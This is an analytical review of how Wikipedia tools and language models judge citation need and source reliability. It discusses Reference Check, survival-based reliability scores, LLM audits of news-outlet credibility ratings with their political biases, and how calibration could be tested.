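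Smaller editions often don't have enough good articles to train a model, so the simplest option is to use one trained on English. Quaremba and colleagues tested this by translating English sentences into ten other languages. Models trained only on English scored up to 87% on the translations, but accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points on sentences that editors had written in those languages. The models evidently worked in the other languages, so the drop probably came from differences in what the articles were about and how their editors cite. Still, the English-trained Llama beat the best commercial result in eight of the ten languages, so an edition with few volunteers has some reason to use it.

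A Wikipedia edition that uses such a model also adopts English Wikipedia's ideas about what needs a source. Baigutanova and colleagues concede that training mainly on English and other Western languages might be "a type of cultural imposition over smaller Wikipedia language communities". Their model can process about 100 languages, but they tested it on ten large editions and advise caution in the others.

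The imposition could also become hard to detect. If Uzbek editors add citations wherever a model trained on larger editions flags a sentence, Uzbek articles will come to follow those editions' citation habits. The predictions of a later model trained on the Uzbek articles will then match the citations in them, and its developers may mistake this match for accuracy. This bias has had little chance to develop so far, because the Foundation first deployed Reference Need for outside companies that reuse Wikipedia's text.

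Featured articles also differ from ordinary ones, which usually have fewer citations than they need. Quaremba and colleagues therefore collected 100 sentences from random articles in each of six languages, with half the sentences labeled as needing a citation, and corrected the labels by hand. After the corrections, 85 of the 99 usable English sentences were labeled as needing one. The trained Llama's measured accuracy in English rose from 63% to 87%, because many of its apparent mistakes had been sentences that needed a citation but lacked one.

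They conclude that the models generalize well, but their figures only weakly support this. A program that flagged every English sentence would have scored 86%. In the other five languages, between 89% and 98% of the sentences needed a citation, so flagging every sentence would have scored far higher than the trained models, which got between 65% and 72%. On ordinary articles, the hard part may be deciding which of the many missing citations to look for first, which these tests don't measure.

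### Asking newcomers for a source

The Wikimedia Foundation has also tested how people respond when software prompts them for a source. Its Reference Check feature uses a simple rule instead of a citation-need model. If a newcomer tries to publish more than 50 characters of new text in an article without adding a reference, they see a prompt to add one. They can add a reference, or decline and give a reason.

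*Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) reports an experiment on 11 Wikipedias between February and April 2024. A randomly chosen half of the participants could see the message. The analysis covered unregistered editors and those with 100 or fewer edits. In the group with the message, 42.4% of the edits that added new text included a reference and were not undone by another editor within 48 hours, compared with 19% in the control group.

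People also completed 10% fewer of their edits when the message appeared, a fall of 6.4 percentage points. On phones the decline was 24.3%, compared with 3.1% on desktop computers, perhaps because finding and pasting a source is awkward on a small screen. However, the control figure covers all edits that people tried to publish, because Neisler couldn't tell which of them would have triggered the message until people had published them. Some of those edits already had references or were small corrections, which people may be more likely to finish anyway, so the comparison may overstate the decline. As a check, the number of published edits that added new text was about 7% lower in the group with the message (10,072 compared with 10,875), assuming that the two groups started out the same size.

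Edit quality improved slightly, if reverts are a good measure of it. Other editors undid 23.4% of the edits that had triggered the message, compared with 25.6% of similar edits in the control group. A later test by the Wikimedia Foundation found a larger drop, from 29.3% to 25.3%. In the 2024 experiment, the group with the message produced about 6% fewer of these edits that survived (6,321, compared with 6,758 in the control group), but roughly five times as many surviving edits with a reference (2,786, compared with 564).

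The lower revert rate doesn't prove that the text became more accurate. The message may have discouraged people whose edits others would have undone anyway. Editors may also be less likely to remove a sentence with a citation, whatever the citation contains. Redi and colleagues cite earlier research by Andrea Forte and others, who found that Wikipedia's editors add citations mainly to protect text they expect someone to remove. Some of the new references, or the text they accompanied, were evidently poor, because among edits with a reference, other editors undid 14.8% in the group with the message and 9.6% in the control group. Neisler didn't examine which sources people had added, leaving that for later work.

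People gave a reason for declining on about half of the edits where the message appeared. On 12.7% of them, they said the information was common knowledge. This was the most frequent reason among editors in sub-Saharan Africa, though the experiment recorded only about 200 edits with new text from the region in each group. Some of these editors may have misunderstood the rule. Others may have had no published source to cite, like an editor writing about the village's water-sharing arrangement in the earlier example.

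## Models that predict which sources are reliable from editing records

How editors treat a citation is some evidence about its source. Editors often delete citations to websites they distrust, so a citation that survives hundreds of edits has probably satisfied many editors. A program could estimate a website's reliability from how long its citations last, without reading the article or the source, and the method would be the same in Uzbek as in English. It could also cover sources that editors will never have time to discuss. Wikipedia's perennial sources list rates a little over a thousand websites, whereas D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, found citations to 376,566 websites in articles on five subjects.

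### How well editing records predict Wikipedia's ratings

D'Ignazi and colleagues collected the complete editing histories of about 84,000 English articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, and of their versions in other languages. They calculated 52 features for each cited website. Four measure popularity, such as the number of articles that cite the site. Sixteen measure permanence, or how long citations to the site stay in articles, counted in days or edits. The other 32 describe the editors involved, such as how many added or removed the site and what share of them were registered.

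The researchers also needed examples with known answers, which they took from a March 2023 copy of the English list. They counted generally reliable sites as reliable, combined the three lowest categories into "unreliable", and left out the 137 sites on which editors had reached no consensus. Their model is a boosted-tree classifier, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Here each tree tests a single condition, such as whether citations to a site last for more than a certain share of the days since someone first added them.

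The researchers tested the model on one website at a time, after training it on the others. Across all five subjects, the English data included 234 unreliable sites and 159 reliable ones. Based on the published rates, the model correctly identified about 192 of the unreliable sites and wrongly flagged about 24 of the reliable ones. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups, was 0.83. It did best on COVID-19 articles (0.88) and worst on history (0.75).

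In the climate articles, the strongest predictor was who removed a site's citations for the last time. A site was more likely to be unreliable if registered editors made most of these final removals. Sites whose citations lasted longer were more likely to be reliable. Links to Twitter had been in place for an average of 56% of the days since someone first added them, and the model correctly classed Twitter as unreliable. The figure was 71% for ResearchGate, where academics post their papers. The model classed ResearchGate as reliable, but the list doesn't, because nobody reviews uploads there. Editors may keep the links because they often lead to free copies of peer-reviewed articles. A copy of a sound article is as accurate as the original, so this mistake comes partly from giving a whole website one rating.

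Some of the other disagreements could be useful to editors. The list calls the Huffington Post fairly reliable on non-political topics, but the model gave it only 0.07 out of 1 in COVID-19 articles, perhaps because the pandemic had become political. The list rates Science-Based Medicine generally reliable, but the model gave it 0.20 in biology articles. Editors of those articles may prefer to cite journals, in which case the low score isn't evidence that the site gets things wrong. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest using such cases to decide which ratings to review, which seems a better use of the model than replacing the ratings.

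The test was easier than the job the model would have to do. It excluded sources that editors couldn't agree on, and it included only sites that people had noticed and argued about, which have unusually full editing records. The 0.83 therefore doesn't measure how well the model would do on a website that only three articles cite.

### Other languages, with English answers

Macro F1 was about 0.80 in the seven languages with the most active editors, including English, and about 0.65 in the next 37 or so languages. It varied widely in the smallest editions. In the team's early results, the large and medium-sized languages other than English scored between 0.65 and 0.75, so the final figures are better for the large ones.

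On climate change, a separate model for each language beat random guessing in only 44% of the smallest editions, mainly because there were too few edits to learn from. Models trained on English did even worse, falling below random guessing in over 70% of the small languages. A model trained on all languages together did much better once the researchers converted each feature to a rank within its own language, so that a citation counted as long-lived only relative to others in that language. It beat random guessing in more than 65% of the small languages, and it beat the language's own model in 47%.

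However, the answers for every language came from the English list. A low score for Russian could mean that Russian editors' behavior is hard to interpret, or that they disagree with English editors about which sources are good. Russian Wikipedia's own list overlaps little with the English one, so disagreement is a real possibility. A model that scored perfectly for Russian would have learned to predict English editors' opinions from Russian editors' behavior.

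### The Reference Risk score

The Wikimedia Foundation runs a system called Reference Risk that uses similar records. *Request to host the Reference Risk Model on LiftWing*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the Foundation's developers track their work, describes the plan for collecting the system's data. Each month, software would go through Wikipedia's history and record, for each website in each language, how many articles have cited it, how many editors have added it, how long the citations lasted, and what share of later edits they survived. The software also records the site's category on the English list and on the local list, if there is one.

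In 2026, a developer called DLynch ran the system on the English article about castles and posted the results in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate technical feasibility of surfacing Reference Score suggestions within Suggestion Mode*. Among the websites cited in the article's 16 references, the survival ratio, which is the share of edits that a website's citations survive, ranged from 0.69 for YouTube to 0.97 for Mexico's National Museum of History.

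In the 2023 study of Wikipedia's references, "reference risk" meant the share of an article's citations that go to deprecated or blacklisted sites, so it depended entirely on which sites were listed. The production score of the same name is supposed to be broader. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* describes it as a combined score for all the references on a page, based on factors such as "domain survival probability", with higher scores meaning less reliable references. If so, the two measures should often differ. An article citing only obscure, unlisted sites that editors keep deleting would score zero on the 2023 measure but high on one based on survival.

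The output for the castle article fits the older definition better. Its risk score was exactly 0.0, although none of its sources had a perfect survival ratio and editors rate YouTube generally unreliable. A score built from survival ratios would probably not be exactly zero, but the share of citations to deprecated and blacklisted sites would be, because the article cites none. However, Enterprise's sample record has a score of 0.743. Under the older definition, about three-quarters of that article's citations would be to such sites, when the average in the 2023 study was below 1%. The sample may be only a placeholder. Enterprise adds to the confusion by illustrating the production score with charts of the 2023 measure. A customer who relied only on Enterprise's description could think a zero means that editors seldom remove the article's sources, when it may mean only that none of them is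 deprecated or blacklisted.

### Why a bad source can last and a good one disappear

Suppose 100 little-read articles cite a hobbyist's website that makes up the opening dates of old railway stations. In a year, editors check five of those citations and remove four. Meanwhile, 100 articles about a disputed dam cite a careful regional newspaper. Editors check 80 of those citations, and a group that supports the dam removes 24. The website keeps 96% of its citations and the newspaper keeps 76%, so the website looks more reliable if sources are judged by how many of their citations survive.

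Knowing how often editors checked each source would help correct for a lack of attention, but not for a group that is wrong and persistent. Of the citations they checked, editors rejected 80% of the website's and 30% of the newspaper's, which puts the two in the right order. But if the dam's supporters were more determined and removed 72 of the newspaper's 80 checked citations, its rejection rate would be 90%, and it would again look worse than the website.

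The Mexican museum in the castle article has the highest ratio of all, 0.97, based on only six articles and five editors. Brill, an academic publisher, has a lower ratio of 0.83, but 3,724 articles cite it and 2,209 editors have added it. The museum may be an excellent source on its own building, but its higher ratio is poor evidence that it is more reliable than Brill.

D'Ignazi and colleagues' model is partly protected against both problems because it includes the number of articles that cite a site and the number of people who removed it. Four people deleting a newspaper everywhere would look different from forty people doing so independently. But since each tree uses only one feature, the model can't learn that long survival means less for a site few people have seen. Deeper trees could have learned this, but the researchers tried them and saw no improvement, perhaps because a few hundred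 rated sites are too few to learn it from. They also warn that the model may favor general sources over specialized ones, since a site that many articles cite builds up stronger signs of permanence.

The labels don't protect against a determined group either. If the dam's supporters also win the discussion about the newspaper, it will be listed as unreliable, and a model that predicts it is unreliable will be scored as correct.

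### When a rating causes the removals that support it

A source's rating can change how long citations to it survive. Suppose editors deprecate a newspaper whose accuracy never changes. Software warns people who try to cite it, a bot removes some new links, and editors work through the old ones. Citations to the newspaper then disappear much faster, as those to other listed sources did in the 2023 study. Anyone looking only at survival would conclude that the newspaper had become much less reliable. If an editor later asked to restore it, opponents could point to the low survival as fresh evidence, even though much of it resulted from the original decision. They would be making the same mistake as the judge in the outage example who counted a reprint as a second source.

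A good rating can also reinforce itself. Editors have less reason to check citations to a source they have already approved, so its mistakes stay in articles and its survival ratio stays high.

Some of the removals aren't separate human judgments. The blacklist stops people from saving links to 569 of the sites on D'Ignazi and colleagues' copy of the list. XLinkBot, which removes deprecated links that new users add, has a registered account, so its deletions probably count toward the model's strongest predictor unless the researchers filtered them out.

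In a test that bears on this loop, D'Ignazi and colleagues retrained the English model on the same amount of data, using only edits made before July 2018, when editors introduced the list. Its predictions were notably worse than those of the model that used later edits. The researchers see this as support for earlier findings that references improved after the list appeared. But the same result would appear if editors had simply begun following the list's instructions on which sites to remove. Some sources, such as CNET, also changed between 2018 and 2023, which would make older edits a worse guide to newer ratings.

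The older edits were still useful to the model, which did about as well with them as models for other languages did. So the list didn't create the whole connection between survival and ratings. This is the best evidence in the study that editors' everyday behavior contains information that doesn't come from the list. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because many of the people who removed a source before 2018 may have helped rate it afterwards.

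The Foundation may also strengthen the loop. DLynch was testing the system for a possible feature that would show editors a suggestion beside any citation whose source scored below a chosen threshold. If editors then removed those citations, the source's survival ratio would fall further, and the next update could lead to more suggestions. DLynch also doubted that the system could distinguish a website that nobody had ever cited from one that editors had thoroughly removed. A removed source would have no new citations to help its score recover.

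### Separating reliability from editors' influence

The Foundation could limit this effect by showing the suggestions on a random half of articles and calculating survival only from the other half, so that the suggestions don't directly influence the score. Comparing the two halves would also show how many removals the suggestions cause.

Finding out whether survival reflects reliability takes more data. Wikipedia records every edit, but not every time someone reads a source and leaves the citation alone. Counts of clicks on citations would roughly show how much scrutiny each source gets. The reason for each removal also matters, since an editor may delete a citation because the link is dead, a better source exists, or the source doesn't support the sentence. Only the last reason is a complaint about the evidence, and even then whoever wrote the sentence may be at fault.

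The most important missing data are independent checks of whether the sources' statements are accurate. Researchers could take a random sample of statements from each source, including sources whose citations editors had removed. People who don't know the source's rating could then compare the statements with records such as court documents or official measurements. If sources with higher survival made fewer errors than others with the same rating and similar scrutiny, survival would help predict reliability beyond what the rating already predicts.

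D'Ignazi and colleagues tried one outside standard, the credibility ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check. When the model used the same features to predict those ratings, its macro F1 was only 0.61. Just 32% of the outlets it classed as having low credibility had that rating, and it found 55% of the outlets that did. The 32% may be low partly because few of the sources Wikipedia cites have low credibility.

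Media Bias/Fact Check covers 272 of the 1,156 sources on Wikipedia's list, and D'Ignazi and colleagues describe its credibility ratings as weakly aligned with editors' judgments. They conclude that Wikipedia needs its own models, which makes sense if the aim is to tell editors what other editors will accept. For an AI company that wants to know which sources are accurate, the mismatch is a reason for caution. Either at least one of the two sets of ratings is often a poor guide to accuracy, or they measure different things, and a model's agreement with either set wouldn't show which explanation is right.

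### Selling the scores to other companies

Wikimedia Enterprise supplies Reference Risk and Reference Need with each article, whether customers download articles in bulk, request them one at a time or receive regular updates. It presents Reference Risk as one of several "credibility signals" that companies can use to decide which Wikipedia text to accept. It suggests using these signals to train language models, support retrieval systems and choose facts for the information panels in search results.

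Much less is known about what customers do with the score. Enterprise's descriptions of it don't name any AI developer that uses it. During development, a staff member asked for a way to record Enterprise's requests to the model, but a count of requests wouldn't show whether a customer had dropped an article because of its score. Wikipedia's text matters to AI developers. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI, for example, repeated it several times in a training collection called the Pile, according to Wikimedia Enterprise. If several large developers filtered that text with the same score, an error in the score could affect all their models, and their users would have no sign of it. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) warns of a related problem, that Wikimedia could remain widely used but become "structurally invisible" in AI systems.

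The score also gives customers less than Enterprise set out to provide. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reference Quality {Content Integrity}* proposes giving companies the community's appraisals of sources to help them "judge the claims they are ingesting". To judge a claim, a company needs to know which source supports it. The Foundation's system can return a separate record for each reference, but the plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate reference-risk and reference-need scores to structured-data* was to retrieve those records and leave them out of the data sent to customers. An article with 20 citations, one of them to a deprecated tabloid, has a risk of 0.05 under the 2023 formula, whether the tabloid supports an actor's birthplace or an accusation of fraud.

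Even the separate records leave out most of what editors decided, because each has only one field for a website's category on the English list. A single category can't express the Anti-Defamation League's rating, which depends on the subject, or CNET's three ratings, one for each period. In the castle output, *The Guardian* has the label "No consensus". The perennial sources list has had separate entries for the newspaper, which editors consider generally reliable, and its blogs, on which they have no consensus. The software may have applied the blogs' category to the whole website.

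Some editors anticipated this problem when the Foundation began planning to give newcomers feedback on their sources. One of them, Sdkb, asked for control over the list and room to add context and conditions, because a source's status is "far from just a binary reliable/unreliable switch", according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The Foundation plans to let volunteers edit the list and report problems with the feedback.

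A publisher's reliability rating is harder to contest when an AI company receives it only as a number. The *Daily Mail* could answer the reasons that editors gave for restricting it, and editors can reopen the question with new evidence. YouTube's survival ratio of 0.69 combines the actions of thousands of people who never had to agree on a reason, so YouTube has no closing statement to dispute and nobody in particular to ask for a correction.

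## How well language models rate news sources when asked

A language model can rate a source without any editing records. Someone types an outlet's name, asks how credible it is, and gets a score with a short explanation. The score shows what the model has learned about the outlet, but it may not match how the model chooses between sources when it writes an answer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) measures those choices separately.

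Yang and Menczer (2023) ran the largest audit of such scores, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, in which they gave models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. They have since updated the study, which now covers nine models from 2024: four from OpenAI, three from Meta and two from Google. Each model had to score a site from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high), or answer −1 if it had no knowledge of it. The models couldn't search the web or read the sites.

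Yang and Menczer compared the models' scores with a list that combines six sets of human ratings. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two raters rank the sites in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the human experts.

So the models have much in common with each other that they don't share with the experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarize the descriptions of each outlet in their training data, and that the companies train on much the same text. If so, consulting more models won't help much. Given these correlations, averaging the rankings of all nine would raise the agreement with experts only from 0.50 to about 0.55. Better models may not help much either, since the older GPT-3.5 also scored 0.50.

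Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to rate a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller ones more often made up information. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 random sites by hand and found clear errors in which a model scored a site it had failed to identify or described the wrong organization. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Declining is the better response, but a search tool that finds a page on an unfamiliar site still needs a way to handle that page.

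### The effect of a political identity

Yang and Menczer also told the models to identify as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican, and had them rate 2,683 sites with a known US political audience. They measured bias by subtracting the experts' rating of each site from the model's. All nine models favored right-leaning sites when told to be Republican, and eight favored left-leaning ones when told to be Democrats. With no identity, seven of the nine favored left-leaning sites. The Independent identity removed the measurable bias in five models and brought the ratings closer to the experts' than no identity did. An operator can therefore change a model's ratings with one sentence of instructions that users never see.

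Subtracting the experts' ratings from a model's can make the model appear politically biased when it may only be using more of the scale. In this collection, the experts rated left-leaning sites higher on average. Suppose they give a left-leaning site 0.8 and a right-leaning one 0.5, and a model gives them 0.9 and 0.4. The model then appears to favor the left by 0.1 and penalize the right by 0.1.

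### NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check

Most audits of this kind depend on two professional raters. One is NewsGuard, a US company whose trained journalists score each outlet on nine criteria, including whether it corrects its errors and discloses its owner. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that the scores measure an outlet's credibility, not the accuracy of individual articles.

Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets separately for political bias, factual reporting and overall credibility. Its entry *BDNews24* rates a Bangladeshi news site's factual reporting as "mixed" and its credibility as low, citing poor sourcing and one-sided coverage that leaves out criticism of the government. This is a reasonable complaint, since an outlet can mislead readers by omission even if every sentence it prints is true, but it concerns more than the share of statements that are false.

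The two raters mostly agree, though they differ on a fair number of outlets. Earlier research by Hause Lin and others found a correlation of 0.81 between their ratings, according to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026).

Outlets across the political spectrum have criticized or sued NewsGuard over low ratings, but its most powerful opponent is the US government. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who went on to chair the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. He later said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and rated outlets going back to 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from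 NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC also approved a merger between two advertising groups on a condition that effectively stopped one of them, Omnicom, from using NewsGuard.

NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling these actions retaliation for its journalism. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) sides with the company and links the dispute to the poor rating it gave Newsmax, a conservative channel. The FTC replied that NewsGuard could not show retaliation and had misdescribed Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*, 2026).

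In April the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, in what it describes as action against collusion between the largest agencies (FTC, 2026). The three may no longer direct an advertiser's money according to outlets' "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then withdrew its demand for records. NewsGuard argued that the settlement did it further harm, but a judge refused an injunction because the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. A federal appeals court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm in October 2026 (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

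Nobody in this dispute has tested whether the ratings are accurate, but the dispute does show the danger of depending on only a few raters. If NewsGuard softened its ratings to keep its customers, or went out of business, that would affect every model that developers train or test on those ratings.

### The criteria that models and people choose

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had six models from 2024 and 2025 classify 2,286 English-language outlets as reliable or unreliable. In the main test, the models read the text of each outlet's homepage. They labeled as unreliable between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but some also gave that label to many outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable. GPT-4o mini did so for 32% of the reliable outlets and Llama 4 Maverick for 35%.

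About half of the outlets in this test were unreliable. Suppose a search tool encounters 1,000 outlets and only 100 are unreliable. At the same error rates, GPT-4o mini would reject at most 97 of the 100 unreliable outlets and 288 of the 900 reliable ones. About three-quarters of the outlets it rejected would therefore be reliable by NewsGuard's standard.

Among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues compared outlets that NewsGuard had put in the same category, so the way a model uses the rating scale is less likely to explain this difference than the one in Yang and Menczer's audit. When the models listed the homepage words that had decided their verdicts, they often included "trump" and "biden" for unreliable outlets, though a newspaper that covers national politics can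 hardly avoid either name.

Reading a source's homepage improved the models' ratings surprisingly little. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 when given only the web address and 0.86 when it read the page, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Loru and colleagues conclude that models rely on associations from training rather than on reasoning about evidence. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, since a journalist could also rate a familiar newspaper without opening it.

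They then compared a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50 non-expert Italian adults. The model and the participants each picked five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The test covered 31 Italian outlets, and each person saw six. Both the people and the model ranked factual accuracy first. The model also usually put transparency about ownership in its top three, while people seldom chose it and paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing.

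The people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The model's were, because it identified all the unreliable outlets, but it also rejected about 80% of the outlets that people considered reliable. Its agreement with NewsGuard doesn't show that it was better at detecting false reports. NewsGuard's criteria include ownership, so a model that weighs ownership will tend to agree with NewsGuard whether or not that makes it more accurate.

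Developers can write down the criteria instead of leaving the model to choose them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an AI judge that sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets such as RT and Xinhua. A formula from a panel of experts turns these labels into a score out of 100. A publisher could dispute a state-control flag because it has a definition, but the labels are only indirect evidence of accuracy.

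### Outlets in Bangladesh, Germany and the United States

Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, applied Yang and Menczer's method to Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets, using nine models from 2024. On average, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with each other and 0.45 with human experts' ratings, close to the earlier figures.

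The study is too small to strengthen them much. With 20 outlets, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.74. The experts were 32 people with a background in journalism or media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29. They gave two newspapers a perfect average of 1.0, possibly because few of them knew those newspapers well enough to score them. Prama and Islam also didn't ask the questions in Bangla.

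In one study, language models gave outlets linked to the Awami League about 1.5 times the credibility of those linked to its main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. But the models themselves had assigned the outlets to parties. Human experts classed 19 of the 20 outlets as independent and none as supporting the Nationalist Party. The result shows that the models associate that party with low credibility. It can't show that they underrate outlets that support the party, because by the experts' labels there weren't any in the sample.

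*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found much closer agreement with experts. The researchers asked three openly available models, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and GPT-OSS, to rate 27 US and 20 German outlets. The models' ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting ratings at 0.80 to 0.84 for the US outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. The outlets are well known, and the researchers chose them partly to cover a wide range of quality, so they are easier to rank than thousands of obscure sites.

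For the US outlets, they also used a YouGov survey of how far the public trusts each one:

| Group | Correlation with the three models | Correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |

Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning only because they follow experts, whose ratings are closer to Democrats' views. That can't be the whole explanation, because two studies, one by Yang and Menczer and the other by Loru and colleagues, found that models lean left even relative to the experts.

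The correlations reported for Independents are also inconsistent with the other figures. If a model's ranking correlates at 0.80 with the experts' ranking, and the experts' ranking correlates at 0.77 with Independents', the model's ranking must correlate with Independents' at 0.2 or higher. The reported values are lower, so the correlations can't all come from the same model ratings. The researchers probably changed the answer scale to match each survey. If so, the models ranked the outlets quite differently on YouGov's scale, and their low agreement with the public may be due as much to the wording as to politics.

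The models' training data may also have included the ratings. GPT-OSS named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, another rater in the study, in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so in 0.04%. Naming a rater doesn't prove that the model memorized its ratings, and a model can repeat a rating without naming its source. Wenzel Neves and colleagues say they can't tell whether the high correlations come from the models' judgment or from memorized ratings.

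### A test on a 2026 model

The newest model in these audits is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to sort 60 websites into low, medium and high credibility from its own knowledge. Its ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Half of the sites were new, so the model may have known little about them. Eldifrawi and colleagues also tried the method from *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025), which asks a model questions based on professional fact-checkers' criteria. Most of that method's errors were on new sites.

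Their own system rates an outlet without being given its name. A language model reads the outlet's articles one at a time, compares each with evidence from a Google search, and looks for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. Recent articles count for more, with a weight of 1 for those from the outlet's latest year, 1/2 for the year before, and 1/3 for the year before that. A decision tree then converts the weighted totals into a rating. The system's ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's on 92% of the 60 sites.

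This suggests that checking what an outlet publishes works better than recalling its reputation, but the comparison favors the new system. Its decision tree had learned from other outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check labels, while GPT-5.5 had no such training. In another test, GPT-5.5 could read up to five articles per outlet and still matched only 59%, so access to articles doesn't explain the whole gap.

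The system also needs enough articles from each outlet. Media Bias/Fact Check gives Fox News a low rating, but the system rated it highly credible because the collection held only one Fox article, which happened to be accurate and neutral. In the researchers' error analysis, the system misclassified no outlet with eight or more articles.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

An audit that measures agreement with a professional rater can rank a more accurate model below one that has memorized the rater's ratings. Suppose the rater is right about 85% of outlets. The model that memorized the ratings will agree with the rater every time and also be right about 85% of outlets. A model that is right about 95% of outlets, and makes its mistakes independently of the rater, will agree with the rater on only 81.5%, because both will be right about 80.75% and both wrong about 0.75%.

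*AuthorityBench* (2026) distinguishes a source's authority, meaning its influence and recognition, from the quality of what it publishes. Famous outlets are often accurate, so a model that only recognizes famous names would also get a respectable correlation with expert ratings. It would do worst on small outlets, where users most need help.

### How to test calibration

Most of the scores in these audits, like Wikipedia's categories, can't be tested for calibration, because a score of 0.8 on a scale from "very low" to "very high" credibility doesn't predict an error rate. Correlation can't detect overconfidence either, because it depends only on the order of the scores, as AUC does.

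A proper test would ask the model for the probability of a checkable outcome, such as at least 95% of an outlet's factual statements over the next three months being correct. Researchers would then group the outlets by the probability the model gave and count how many in each group met the standard. Using statements published after the model's training would rule out memorized answers.

The choice of outcome matters. Published corrections are easy to count, but a careful newspaper may print more of them than a careless one that never admits a mistake. Fact-checkers' verdicts are better evidence about each claim, but fact-checkers tend to choose prominent and suspicious claims, so an obscure outlet may have no verdicts. The fairest outcome is again the accuracy of a random sample of statements, checked blind.

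The results also have to be split into groups. Suppose a model rates 800 outlets, giving each either a 90% or a 60% chance of being reliable, and checkers later find the following:

| Outlets | Reliable among those rated 90% | Reliable among those rated 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 405 of 450 (90%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Little-known local | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| All | 450 of 500 (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |

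The bottom row is perfectly calibrated. But 90% of the local outlets are reliable whichever score they got, so users can learn nothing about them from the lower score, except perhaps that the model was unfamiliar with them. A search tool that cited only outlets rated 80% or higher would exclude 100 of the 150 local outlets, 90 of them wrongly. The bottom row doesn't show this error because the model overrates the well-known outlets it scored at 60%, which offsets its underrating of the local ones.

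Yang and Menczer split their sites into ten groups by popularity and found no clear link between popularity and agreement with experts. But they calculated a correlation within each group, which would stay the same if a model rated every unpopular site lower by the same amount. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the bias in this example.

No published audit appears to have carried out the full test, though several have done parts of it:

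| Part of the test | Closest work so far |
|---|---|
| Results by political leaning | Yang and Menczer; Loru and colleagues |
| Results by country | Wenzel Neves and colleagues, for the US and Germany; Prama and Islam, for Bangladesh alone |
| Results by language | Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked in English and German; Loru and colleagues tested 31 Italian outlets |
| Results by popularity | Yang and Menczer; Mujahid and colleagues |
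| Outlets grouped by stated probability | None |
| Later corrections, or blind checks of random statements, as the outcome | None |

Splitting the results takes a large sample. If a model gives ten local outlets a 60% chance each of being reliable and nine turn out to be, that could still be luck, because nine or more would be reliable about 5% of the time even if the model were calibrated. Checking 50 statements from each of 800 outlets would mean 40,000 checks. Software could do much of this work, since Eldifrawi and colleagues' system judged whether articles were factual and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.89 with the majority view of three people. People would still need to check a random share, because a language model that checks the statements may make the same mistakes as the model that rated the outlets.

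## Experiments that change only the name of the source

Researchers measure how much a source's name affects what a model chooses, rather than how it rates the source, by changing only the name attached to a text. Suppose a model must recommend one of two reports that contain the same facts about outages, one labeled with the newspaper's name and the other with the trade magazine's. The researchers then swap the labels. They also run both versions in reverse order, because some models favor whatever comes first. A model that considers only the text, or only the order, will choose the report with the newspaper's label in two of the four trials. If it chooses that label in all four, it is responding to the name.

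Researchers call this tendency a latent source preference, and it can be reasonable. When two reports contain the same facts, a careful reader would pick the more reliable publisher every time, even if one were right 90% of the time and the other 89%. A source that wins every comparison may therefore have only a small advantage. To measure that advantage, researchers have to give the less favored source the better text.

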